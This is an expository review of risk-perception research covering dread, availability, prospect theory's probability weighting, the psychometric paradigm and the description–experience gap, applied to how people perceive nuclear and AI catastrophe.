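# Dread, availability and the description–experience gap in how people perceive catastrophe

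## Learning about catastrophe by living through it or being told about it

Research on risk perception examines which hazards people fear, how likely they think harm is, and what they will do or pay to avoid it. People learn about danger by living through events or by being told about them. Most adults have learned plenty about traffic, flu and bad weather in both ways, but almost everything they know about the largest catastrophes comes from being told.

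Very few living people have experienced a nuclear attack. According to the Associated Press's *Hiroshima marks 81st atomic bomb anniversary* (2026), 91,105 survivors of the atomic bombings were still alive in August 2026, roughly one person in 90,000 worldwide. Their average age was over 86, and the youngest were too small in 1945 to remember the attack clearly. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, meaning an event in which AI systems, or people using them, kill very large numbers of people. People therefore form opinions about both from words, numbers, images and analogies, such as a museum photograph, a film, an expert's percentage or a comparison with an earlier technology.

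It is hard to predict whether people will fear a catastrophe too much or too little. Dread could push fear well above what the odds justify, and so could availability, the ease with which examples come to mind. But people also worry little about things that have never happened to them or anyone they know. Psychologists have found that people's choices differ systematically depending on whether they read the odds or learn them by watching outcomes, and they call this the description–experience gap.

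### Hazards, odds and losses

A hazard is an activity, technology or event that can cause harm, such as influenza, driving, nuclear power or nuclear war. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) uses a narrower definition in *Hazard*. It excludes armed conflict, which would rule out nuclear war.

*Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes frequency probabilities from subjective ones. A frequency probability is the share of times an event would happen if the same situation were repeated forever. A subjective probability is a degree of belief. Someone who gives an event a 10% probability is exactly as unsure of it as of drawing a red ball from an urn in which 10% of the balls are red. Epidemiologists can count cases to estimate how often a vaccine causes seizures. Nobody can estimate the chance of a nuclear war next year that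 way, so a "2% chance" of one is somebody's degree of belief. Anyone who accuses the public of exaggerating such a danger therefore has to say what they are comparing the public's estimate with.

An expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. A 1% yearly chance of an accident that would kill a million people comes to 10,000 expected deaths a year, even though nobody would die in ninety-nine years out of a hundred. Aven and colleagues caution that expected consequences can be informative for large populations and for individual risk, but not otherwise. That caution seems to apply to a single event that either kills a million people or does not happen.

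Perceived risk is how risky people say a hazard is. It need not match expected deaths. The standard example of a mismatch is nuclear power, which the public has long rated as very risky.

In the choice experiments, a rare event is usually an outcome with a probability of 20% or less. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, uses this threshold and acknowledges that it is somewhat arbitrary. Few homeowners would call a one-in-five chance of a fire rare. The large difference between 20% and one in a million matters when applying laboratory results to catastrophes.

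### What parents read and what doctors see

Hertwig and colleagues illustrate the two ways of learning with the childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. Parents who look up the side effects read that up to 1 child in 1,000 will develop a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 will have a seizure. Doctors can read the same figures, but they have also vaccinated many children, and few doctors have seen a bad reaction. If people give a rare harm more or less weight depending on how they learned of it, parents and doctors could disagree about the vaccine even when they agree on the figures.

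The parents are deciding from description, and a doctor who goes by past patients is deciding from experience. *Experience and description* (Hertwig, Hogarth and Lejarraga, 2018) defines description as a full or partial summary of a situation in symbols, such as words, numbers or images. An author always chooses what to include. A description can also cover events that have never happened to anyone, which experience cannot. Experience is the process and the result of living through events. It carries immediate authority for the person who had it, and it is hard not to learn from.

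When a harm is rare, though, people mostly experience it not happening. If each injection has a probability p of causing a seizure, the chance of seeing at least one seizure in n injections is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 14,000, a doctor who has given a thousand injections has about a 7% chance of having seen a seizure. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, did the same calculation for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, using a seizure rate of 2 in 10,000. A doctor would have to give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing at least one seizure, and 23,024 to have a 99% chance.

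Both papers treat description and experience as ends of a continuum. Stories keep more of the original experience than statistics do. For example, a Hiroshima survivor's talk in a school hall is a description, but it is much closer to the event than a casualty table.

Hertwig and Wulff also sort people by what they have to go on: description only, experience only, both, or neither. First-time parents have description only. Most people alive today have descriptions of nuclear war and the experience of living through years without another nuclear attack on a city. Hertwig and Wulff reserve "neither" for cases in which no experience exists and no one can describe the odds because there is no evidence to base them on. They say research on the description–experience gap has nothing to offer in those cases. There are many descriptions of AI catastrophe but no agreed odds, so it falls somewhere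 between "description only" and "neither". How much people can learn about it from the choice experiments depends on which category it is closer to.

### Prospect theory's weighting function

Under the oldest theory of rational choice, people should pick the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. Later economists replaced the money with utility, the usefulness of the money to its owner, but kept the probabilities. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, also replaces the probabilities. It multiplies the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which is the influence that outcome has on the choice. Researchers infer these weights from people's choices rather than asking people for them.

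In a later version of the theory, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the weight a formula:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is the weight, and g sets how far the curve bends. If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated g at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At those values, the weight is greater than the probability when the probability is small and less when it is large.

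Suppose someone faces a 1% chance of losing $400. With g = 0.69:

- 0.01^0.69 is about 0.042, and 0.99^0.69 is about 0.993.
- Their sum is about 1.035, and raising that to the power 1/0.69 gives about 1.051.
- Dividing 0.042 by 1.051 gives a weight of about 0.04.

A 1% chance therefore has the influence that a 4% chance ought to have. The same formula gives a 10% chance a weight of about 17%, a 50% chance about 45% and a 90% chance about 77%. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people treat impossibility and certainty as reference points, and are less sensitive to changes in probability the further those changes are from either one. On this curve, going from no chance to a 10% chance adds 17 points of weight, while going from 30% to 40% adds about 6.

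The expected loss in the example is $4. Multiplying $400 by the weight gives about $16. The theory also assumes that each extra dollar of loss hurts slightly less than the one before, which lowers the figure to about $10. The median participant in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment treated the gamble as equivalent to a sure loss of $14. When the possible loss was $200 instead, the median answer was $3, while the formula gives about $5. So the curve is a rough guide at probabilities this low.

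Tversky and Kahneman described the formula as a reasonably good approximation for probabilities between 5% and 95%, which leaves out the 1% in the example. They wrote that very small probabilities may be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether". The formula would magnify a one-in-a-million chance about seventyfold, but nothing in their data supports using it for probabilities that small. This makes it hard to apply to catastrophes, many of which have tiny probabilities.

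Tversky and Kahneman fitted the weighting function to choices made by 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford. A computer showed each student a gamble, with its outcomes, probabilities and expected value, next to seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second set of seven amounts narrowed down the sum that the student valued as much as the gamble. The students received a flat $25 and the gambles were hypothetical, though Tversky and Kahneman argued, with some evidence, that real stakes make little difference in choices like these. Because the students always saw the odds on the screen, the function is no guide to how people weight odds they have learned from experience.

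### Estimating, weighting and worrying

Overweighting a rare harm is easy to confuse with overestimating its probability or worrying about it. Consider again a parent who reads that 1 child in 14,000 will have a seizure. A parent who later remembers the figure as 1 in 1,000 is overestimating the probability. A parent who remembers the figure correctly but turns down a vaccine that would be well worth having at those odds may be overweighting the harm. A parent who knows the figure and keeps the appointment, but sleeps badly the night before, is worrying.

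This explanation is tentative because the parent who refuses might weight the odds correctly but find the thought of a seizure unbearable. In prospect theory, that would affect the value of the outcome but not its weight. Experimenters can vary the amounts and the odds of a gamble separately to work out which is responsible, but they can't do that with a sick child, let alone with the end of a civilisation.

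Weights are also "as if" quantities. Hertwig and Wulff stress that researchers compare them with the true odds, which can differ from the frequencies a person has seen. For example, a doctor who has never seen a seizure and recommends vaccination as though seizures never happened is underweighting them, even though the recommendation fits the doctor's years of experience. People's estimates can also differ from their weights. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, report that students overestimated the chance of a rare loss while choosing as if it hardly mattered.

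Ferrer, Klein and colleagues (2018), in *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?*, measured worry separately from judged likelihood. They give the example of a brain tumour. Most people would agree that their chance of getting one is extremely low, but some of them fear it anyway, and others have a gut feeling of vulnerability because they can easily imagine the diagnosis. For each of 32 health threats, the researchers asked people how likely they thought they were to get it, how fearful they were of it, and how far they agreed that they felt very vulnerable to it. In a pilot study with 116 people, judged likelihood and fear correlated at about 0.2 to 0.5, depending on the threat, where 1 would mean the two always moved together. A survey that measures only fear or only judged likelihood will therefore miss a good part of the other.

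Different kinds of study measure different parts of how people perceive catastrophe. In questionnaires, researchers can ask people how risky or dreadful any hazard is, even one that does not exist yet, but "very risky" is not a quantity, so no one can mark the answer wrong. Judgments of frequency are easier to check, because researchers can compare people's estimates of, say, annual tornado deaths in their country with death records, where these exist. Choice experiments can reveal decision weights, but only where the experimenter knows the true odds, and the stakes are generally small. The stakes are serious when people give up flying or move house after a real disaster or attack, but behaviour alone seldom shows whether belief, decision weight or worry caused it. An AI catastrophe has no death records, known odds or aftermath, so researchers have to ask people what they think of it, sometimes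 after giving them something to read.

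## Questionnaire studies of dread and perceived risk

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how much danger society will accept by using accident records rather than asking people. He argued that if millions of people keep skiing, they must find its death rate acceptable given what they get out of it. Researchers use the term "revealed preferences" for preferences inferred from behaviour.

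Starr compared the risk of death from several activities with the monetary value of their benefits. For the same benefit, the public seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives. Acceptable risk also seemed to grow with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk from an activity with twice the benefit.

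Starr's results depended heavily on how the calculations were done. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to his data and found that acceptable risk rose with the 1.8 power of benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit would then multiply the acceptable risk of a voluntary activity by about 3.5 and that of an involuntary one by 64. Their curve for involuntary risks had only three points, because they dropped natural hazards, which Starr had placed arbitrarily on the benefit scale. The benefit estimates also depended on the method. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, while Otway and Cohen got about $100 with an equally defensible method.

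With better data, the main difficulty would still have been that accident records show how many people died but not how dangerous anyone thought the activity was at the time.

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues published a survey that asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. Starr had assumed that society had already settled on roughly the right balance between them. But according to Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, half of the participants' judgments were that an activity should be safer. Participants tolerated somewhat more risk where they saw more benefit, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.42, which gave Starr some support. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, concluded from this and later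 surveys that voluntariness was only one of several influences on which risks people would accept. Familiarity, control, catastrophic potential, fairness and knowledge also seemed to matter.

### From ratings to factors

In the psychometric paradigm, researchers give participants a list of hazards. The 1978 list ranged from nuclear power and handguns to food colouring and home appliances. Participants consider the risk of dying from each hazard, give the least risky a score of 10 and score the others in proportion, so a hazard scored 200 is judged twenty times as risky as the least risky one. These scores measure perceived risk.

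Participants then rate every hazard from 1 to 7 on a set of characteristics. The 1978 study had nine:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well science understands it
- whether skill or care can prevent harm
- whether the risk is new
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it "on the level of a gut reaction"
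- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

The dread question asks what "people" dread. A participant could give nuclear power a 7 because everyone else seemed frightened of it.

The researchers next average the ratings across participants, which leaves one number for each hazard on each characteristic. Here is an invented example with four hazards and four characteristics:

| Hazard | Dread | Kills many at once | New | Poorly understood |
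|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large dam | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Food additive | 2 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Gene-editing laboratory | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Bicycle | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Hazards with high dread ratings also tend to have high ratings for killing many people at once (the correlation is 0.92). Newness and poor understanding also correlate at 0.92, but dread and newness are almost uncorrelated (0.04). Two scores, one for "dreadful and deadly to many" and another for "new and poorly understood", would therefore capture 96% of the variation in the table's four columns.

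Factor analysis finds such scores by reducing many correlated ratings to a few underlying dimensions, called factors. A characteristic's loading is its correlation with a factor. In the example, each characteristic has a loading of about 0.98 on one factor and zero on the other. The analysis produces only numbers, so researchers name the factors themselves. They can then plot the hazards on a map with one factor along each axis. The dam and the laboratory would both be at the dreaded end of one axis, but the laboratory would be far higher on the unknown axis.

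In the 1978 loadings, which Fox-Glassman and Weber reprint, dread loaded 0.67 on one factor and 0.60 on the other, so it belonged about equally to both. The familiar version, with a dread factor and an unknown-risk factor, came from later studies with more hazards and more characteristics. In those, lack of control, dread, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and unfair distribution of harm formed the dread factor. Hazards that people saw as new, unobservable, delayed in effect and poorly understood scored high on the unknown-risk factor. A hazard's score on the dread factor therefore combines several ratings, including its rating for dread.

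### Where nuclear power and nuclear weapons came out

Slovic summarized the main results for a wide scientific audience in *Perception of risk* (*Science*, 1987). People often conflate two of these results.

One is a ranking of the 30 activities by perceived risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both put nuclear power first. Members of the Active Club, a business and professional group, put it eighth, and experts in risk assessment put it 20th. These are some of the ranks, as Slovic and colleagues give them:

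| Activity | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Pesticides | 9 | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

Nuclear weapons were not on that list, but they appear in the other result, a map of 81 hazards that the researchers built from ratings of 18 characteristics. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power had the highest scores on the map's dread factor. These scores show what kind of hazard people took them to be, but not where people would rank nuclear weapons for overall risk.

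Slovic and colleagues found that the higher a hazard scored on the dread factor, the riskier lay people said it was and the more they wanted the risk reduced and strictly regulated. No other factor mattered as much. This is the most useful finding in this research for predicting how the public will react to a catastrophe it has never seen. It suggests that people can fear such a catastrophe a great deal without having any particular probability in mind.

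Lay people found X-rays much less dreadful than nuclear power, although both expose people to radiation. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) suggests that nuclear power may owe its reputation to its association with nuclear weapons. That is plausible, but the ratings alone can't confirm it. Doctors use X-rays to help the person being irradiated, and that alone might explain the difference.

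### Deaths in a disastrous year

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein also asked people for death tolls, which are easier to check than risk scores. Participants estimated how many people each activity would kill in an average year, and then how many times higher the toll would be in a disastrous year. For nuclear power, almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than 25% expected 100,000 or more.

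The official *Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the worst credible accident, in the worst weather and near the densest population, would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. It put the odds against such an accident in the following year at about 2,000,000 to 1, assuming 100 operating reactors. Slovic and colleagues thought disaster potential explained much or all of the gap between how risky people said nuclear power was and how many deaths they expected from it in an ordinary year.

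The 3,300 deaths were prompt ones and exclude cancers that would appear years later. Participants may well have been counting those cancers, so they did not necessarily exaggerate the danger thirtyfold or more. *Facts vs. Fears* also recounts that government reviewers were certain the *Reactor Safety Study* had understated its margins of error, though they could not say by how much.

Another problem is that the question told participants to suppose that a disaster had happened, so their answers show how bad they thought it would be, not how likely. Someone who expects 100,000 deaths in a disastrous year, but thinks such a year comes once in a hundred million years, expects fewer deaths per year on average from such disasters than someone who believes the official figures. *Facts vs. Fears* adds that opponents of nuclear power, when they described the accident they imagined, expected a serious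 one within their lifetime. That group, at least, seems to have thought a disaster fairly likely as well as enormous.

### Fifteen experts

*Rating the Risks* also compared people's risk scores with the best available estimates of annual deaths, which existed for 25 of the 30 activities. The experts' average scores correlated with those estimates at 0.92, compared with 0.62 for the League members, 0.50 for the students and 0.56 for the Active Club members. The experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean annual deaths, and their scores had no relation to any of the nine characteristics.

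Lay people could also estimate annual deaths tolerably well when asked, but they meant more than annual deaths by "risk". The League members' and students' risk scores were almost perfectly predictable (a correlation of 0.95) from their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, combined with their ratings of dread and of how often mishaps are fatal. This suggests that a good part of the quarrel over nuclear power was about what ought to count as risk, which statistics on annual deaths would do little to settle.

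This contrast became one of the best-known findings in the field, but it rests on only 15 experts and 95 lay participants. The experts worked on risk assessment in general, so most of them could not have had special knowledge of most of the 30 activities. None of the three lay groups was a representative sample of the American public. The Active Club ranked nuclear power seven places away from where the League and the students ranked it, which is a reason to be wary of generalizing about what "the public" thinks.

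The gap between first and 20th place is wide enough that it probably reflects a real difference. But 15 generalists cannot show that experts in general judge danger by counting deaths. Experts on nuclear war would have no deaths from it to count since 1945, and would have to rely on models and judgment.

### Averages and individuals

Sjöberg, a persistent critic of the psychometric paradigm, argued in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm* (2006) that the paradigm leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained. He thought its many successful replications proved little because almost all of them used the same misleading method.

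Averaging the participants' ratings is the step that attracts the most suspicion. If one participant hates bicycles and another loves them, their quirks cancel out in the average, as does much of the carelessness in people's ratings. The averages therefore look far more orderly than any one person's perception of risk.

Slovic and colleagues found that, across the 30 hazards in their own data, average dread correlated with average perceived risk at 0.68. They then took one hazard at a time and checked whether the participants who gave it a higher dread rating also thought it riskier. The average correlation was 0.19. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation explained, so dread explained 46% of the variation in average perceived risk between hazards, but only about 4% of the variation between participants rating the same hazard. For nuclear power the correlation between participants'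 ratings was 0.24, or about 6% of the variation.

But that comparison changes two things at once. It removes the averaging, and it replaces the question of why people think reactors are riskier than bicycles with the question of why one person fears reactors more than another does. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) separated the two changes in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*. The characteristics explained less when the researchers stopped averaging, and also when they looked at differences between people instead of between hazards. They found that the two effects were similar in size. Sjöberg is therefore right that averaging inflates the results, but it accounts for only part of the drop.

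Slovic and colleagues gave reasonable explanations for the low individual correlations. A single rating contains a lot of noise. People also use scales differently, and some never give anything a 7. If every participant dreads nuclear power, dread cannot explain why some of them consider it riskier than others do. One remedy is to recruit people who disagree, as Gardner and colleagues did in 1982 with 367 people, including Sierra Club members, Rotary Club members, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. They found many of the same relationships between individuals that earlier studies had found between hazards. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) also reports that the usual factors explain individual participants' judgments better than researchers had thought.

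Average ratings are adequate for predicting whether the public will find a reactor accident more frightening than a car crash, but they are poor at predicting who will be frightened. This limits their use in explaining political arguments about technology, most of which are between people who disagree about the same hazard.

### Which hazards and which questions

Factor analysis can only find patterns in the answers to questions that researchers chose to ask. The original scales did not cover trust, blame or outrage, so none of these could appear as a factor, however much people cared about them.

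The results change when people have more freedom in how they respond. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, who asked people how similar various hazards were. Participants considered homicide similar to war and terrorism, even though its ratings on the standard characteristics were very different. In another study, people judged nuclear power to be much like other electric power, presumably because both produce electricity. When Earle and Lindell let people describe industrial hazards in their own words, nobody spontaneously mentioned future generations, which had seemed to matter a good deal in questionnaires that forced people to consider them.

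The defence of the two factors is that Slovic and colleagues found them repeatedly, with different lists of hazards and different groups of people. Splitting nuclear power into narrower hazards, such as uranium mining, waste transport and reactor accidents, made little difference. Still, Slovic and colleagues conceded that there is "no universal cognitive map" and that people look at hazards from several perspectives.

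A more recent test used American surveys about COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. According to *Public health crisis as a stress test*, the nine standard measures did not always fall into the two expected factors. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences consistently went together, as did being unknown to the public and being unknown to scientists. But for two of the four subjects, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. The core of each expected factor therefore seems solid, but which factor control and voluntariness belong to depends on the hazard. Anyone who describes a new catastrophe as "high in dread" should probably report the separate ratings as well.

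### Whether dread causes perceived risk

People may dread a reactor because they have already concluded that it is likely to kill them, in which case perceived risk causes dread. Participants answer all the questions in one sitting, so a correlation between their answers doesn't show which came first. To find out, researchers have to change people's feelings and test whether their judgments of risk change too.

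The ratings do at least show that dread and perceived risk are different. *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* (Gregory and Mendelsohn, 1993) reanalysed ratings that 175 people had given in 1978 and 1979. It examined which characteristics of a hazard predicted its average dread rating and which predicted its perceived risk, holding the other characteristics constant. Expected deaths predicted perceived risk (standardised coefficient 0.37) but had almost no connection with dread (0.05). If dread were just a consequence of perceived risk, the two should have had more similar predictors.

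Gregory and Mendelsohn inferred that making a technology statistically safer may do little to reduce dread of it. This goes a bit further than their evidence, because expected deaths did predict dread, with a coefficient of 0.23, when they regrouped the answers into three broad levels as a check. Dread's link with perceived risk was much stronger, at 0.62.

Gregory and Mendelsohn also found that participants gave lower ratings for both risk and dread to things that bring people pleasure or income. The risk scores therefore seem to reflect partly whether people think a hazard is worth having, even though the question was about the risk of dying. If so, people would rate nuclear war as very risky however unlikely it was, because it has no benefits to lower the score. The study could not test this because it excluded warfare and terrorism, which the researchers considered inherently dangerous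 and beyond the control of ordinary risk managers.

### The 1978 study repeated in 2013

Researchers repeated the survey behind Gregory and Mendelsohn's data in 1987 and got similar results. In August 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study with people recruited online across the United States, using the same 30 activities and nine scales with nearly the same wording. They excluded eight people who had clearly not read the instructions, which left 75. Of these, 33 rated the activities for risk and 42 for benefit, and all 75 rated them on the nine scales.

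The rankings had barely changed in 35 years. The new ranking by perceived risk correlated with the old one at 0.83, and the ranking by benefit at 0.91. Handguns now came first with a score of 77, and nuclear power second with 64. Two factors again accounted for most of the variation in the nine scales (84%, compared with 80% in 1978). The factor most related to dread and severity accounted for 37%, up from 21%, and now included lack of control and involuntariness.

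Nuclear power still had the highest average rating for dread, but it had fallen to tenth on the unknown-risk factor, where it had been an outlier in 1978. Decades of familiarity seem to have made it less mysterious but no less dreaded. Fox-Glassman and Weber caution that both studies are too small for a proper statistical comparison of their factors, and the participants came from different populations, so the shift may not be a real change in attitudes.

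One important result from 1978 did not replicate in 2013. In 1978 people wanted larger reductions in the risks they considered greater, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 depending on whether they had first scored risks or benefits. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from zero in a study of this size. Taken at face value, the newer correlations undermine the idea that frightening hazards create a demand for safety, but they rest on answers that are hard to believe. On average, the participants who had scored risks wanted skiing to be twelve times safer but found the present risks of smoking and handguns acceptable. The lost correlation therefore deserves little weight until someone repeats the study with a larger sample.

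In the 2013 data, perceived risk rose with scores on the dread factor but fell about as strongly with scores on the unknown-risk factor, which complicates the common belief that people fear what is new and unknown. Newness on its own had been almost unrelated to perceived risk in 1978, with a correlation of 0.05, and it dropped out of Gregory and Mendelsohn's analysis as well. Fox-Glassman and Weber did find that newer activities seemed riskier once they held the other eight characteristics constant, but that estimate comes from 30 activities and nine overlapping scales. On balance, Sjöberg seems to be right that novelty matters little. Unfamiliarity alone will not make people fear a catastrophe that nobody has experienced; they also have to see it as deadly, uncontrollable and capable of killing many people at once.

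## Experiments on memory and judged frequency

Researchers can check people's estimates of death tolls against official records, but explaining the mistakes requires working out where the estimates came from. The best-known theory is that people draw them from memory.

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how frequent or likely something is by how easily instances of it come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. For example, someone wondering about the local divorce rate might think of divorces among acquaintances. The shortcut usually works, because people remember common events more easily than rare ones. But famous or vivid things are also easier to remember, so someone who relies on memory will overestimate how common they are.

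Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people judge a group to be larger when its members are easier to remember. They played people recorded lists of 39 names, at one name every two seconds. Two lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and the other two had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Richard Nixon and Elizabeth Taylor counted as very famous, William Fulbright and Lana Turner as less famous. Afterwards, 86 people wrote down the names they could remember, on average 12.3 of the 19 very famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 people said whether their list had contained more men or more women, and 80 wrongly picked the sex with the more famous names.

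### How easily or how many

People recall famous names more easily than less famous ones, but they also recall more of them. The experiment therefore can't show whether people judge frequency by how easily they recall examples or by how many they recall.

Tversky and Kahneman thought people could judge frequency by how easily examples would come to mind, without recalling any. In another of their studies, people had seven seconds to guess how many examples of a category, such as four-legged animals, they could list in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average guess correlated at 0.93 with the average number people listed. But Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005) point out in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* that the theory, as Tversky and Kahneman stated it, fits either judging ease or counting recalled examples. Someone comparing deaths from heart attacks and breast cancer could count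 the deaths they remember or go by how easily such deaths seem to come to mind.

In 1991 the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues tested whether people's judgments depend more on how many examples they recall or on how easily they recall them. They asked people to describe either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, and then to rate how assertive they were. Most people can recall six fairly easily but struggle to reach twelve. Those who described twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those who described six, even though they had produced more evidence of their assertiveness. The difficulty of recall seems to have affected the ratings more than the number of examples did. However, these people were judging their own character, and they might not judge the death toll from tornadoes in the same way.

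### Forty-one causes of death

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) is the most influential study of judged death tolls. The study covered 41 causes of death in the United States, from smallpox, which had killed nobody there since 1949, to heart disease. In one experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters judged which cause in each of 106 pairs killed more people, and how many times more.

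The students chose correctly 71% of the time and the League members 77%. Both groups were fairly reliable when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, but some of their mistakes were large. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only about a fifth of each group chose strokes. The students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many.

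In another experiment, students estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year. These are some of that group's average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of a few wild answers):

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
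| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Emphysema | 21,730 | 3,009 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

Lichtenstein and colleagues found that students overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, switching from one to the other at about 800 deaths a year. Students also gave higher estimates for dramatic causes than for undramatic causes that killed about as many people. Tornadoes and lightning killed similar numbers, but the average estimate for tornadoes was more than five times higher.

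The students in this study put homicides at less than half the true number, though people often cite it as evidence that the public overestimates homicide. They underestimated homicide much less than emphysema, which killed slightly more people. So "overestimated" here can mean "underestimated less than other causes of death", which is a much weaker claim about how frightened people are.

The estimates also depended on the number the researchers supplied. A second group of students, who were told that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year, gave lower estimates for most causes. Their average for botulism was 88, compared with 379 in the first group. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which people start from a number they have and don't move far enough away from it. The changeover point also shifted, to about 250 deaths a year, so neither figure shows where people in general start to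 exaggerate. The extra bias for dramatic causes was almost the same in both groups, which makes it harder to attribute to the supplied number.

Warning people about the bias did not help. Lichtenstein and colleagues told 30 students that publicity and vivid memories could mislead them, and asked them to resist this. These students did no better than students who had not been warned. In a second attempt, the researchers asked students to improve on other people's wrong answers. About 54% of the new answers were closer to the truth when the students had read an explanation of the likely biases, and about 52% when they had not.

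### Regression to the mean

People can overestimate rare causes even without fear or vivid memories. If they know only roughly how common each cause is, their estimates will tend to be closer to the average than the true figures are, an effect called regression to the mean.

Suppose the causes on a list kill an average of 1,000 people each, and every estimate falls a tenth of the way from the true figure towards that average. A cause that kills 10 people gets an estimate of 109, almost eleven times the true figure. A cause that kills 5,000 gets 4,600, only 8% too low. A modest pull towards the average therefore makes people look very alarmist about the rarest causes, even if they feel the same about everything on the list. Hertwig and colleagues used the one-tenth figure in their own calculations, after finding regression of about that size in an earlier set of students' estimates of deaths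 from disease.

Someone who has only a vague idea of how many people botulism kills, but a fair idea of the other numbers on the list, will make smaller errors on average by guessing towards the middle. Estimates also can't go below zero, so someone who is unsure about a cause that kills two people a year has far more room to err upwards than downwards.

Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that availability could also explain this pattern, if people recall about the same number of examples of rare and common causes of death. Hertwig and colleagues tested this by asking 40 people in Germany how many deaths from each cause they could remember among their family, friends and acquaintances. The number they remembered rose with the true death toll (rank correlation 0.77). This counts against the availability explanation and leaves regression as the simpler one.

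Regression towards the average can't explain why people's estimate for tornadoes was much higher than their estimate for lightning, because it would shift the estimates for two causes with similar death tolls by similar amounts. Evidence that dramatic deaths have a special effect therefore has to come from comparisons like this one.

### Deaths in the newspapers

News coverage may distort people's estimates of how often different causes of death occur. Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed 184 days of their local paper, the Eugene *Register-Guard*. It reported 278 deaths from homicide and 29 from suicide, although suicide killed more Americans. It also reported 36 deaths from tornadoes and none from diabetes, breast cancer or tuberculosis.

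In 1979 Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic published a follow-up study of two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States. Slovic and colleagues report that diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. The papers also ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, and the homicide articles were more than twice as long. Across causes of death, the number of deaths a newspaper reported correlated at about 0.70 with people's estimates of the death toll. With the true death toll held constant, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.85 for the two papers.

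These correlations are very high, but they don't show that the newspapers caused the estimates. Slovic and colleagues acknowledged that editors may print what readers already think is important.

The link between coverage and judgment may not even be general. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) searched 816 articles for replications of the 1978 study and found two, from Germany and Switzerland, that had measured both. He ranked causes of death by actual deaths, by coverage and by people's estimates, on a scale from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and compared dramatic causes with undramatic ones. Relative to the ranking by actual deaths, being dramatic moved a cause up by about 0.26 in coverage but only about 0.03 in people's estimates, which was not distinguishable from zero.

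The media exaggerated dramatic deaths in all three countries, but only the original American data showed a reliable matching bias in people's estimates. The combined data were about seven times more probable if people had no such bias than if they had one.

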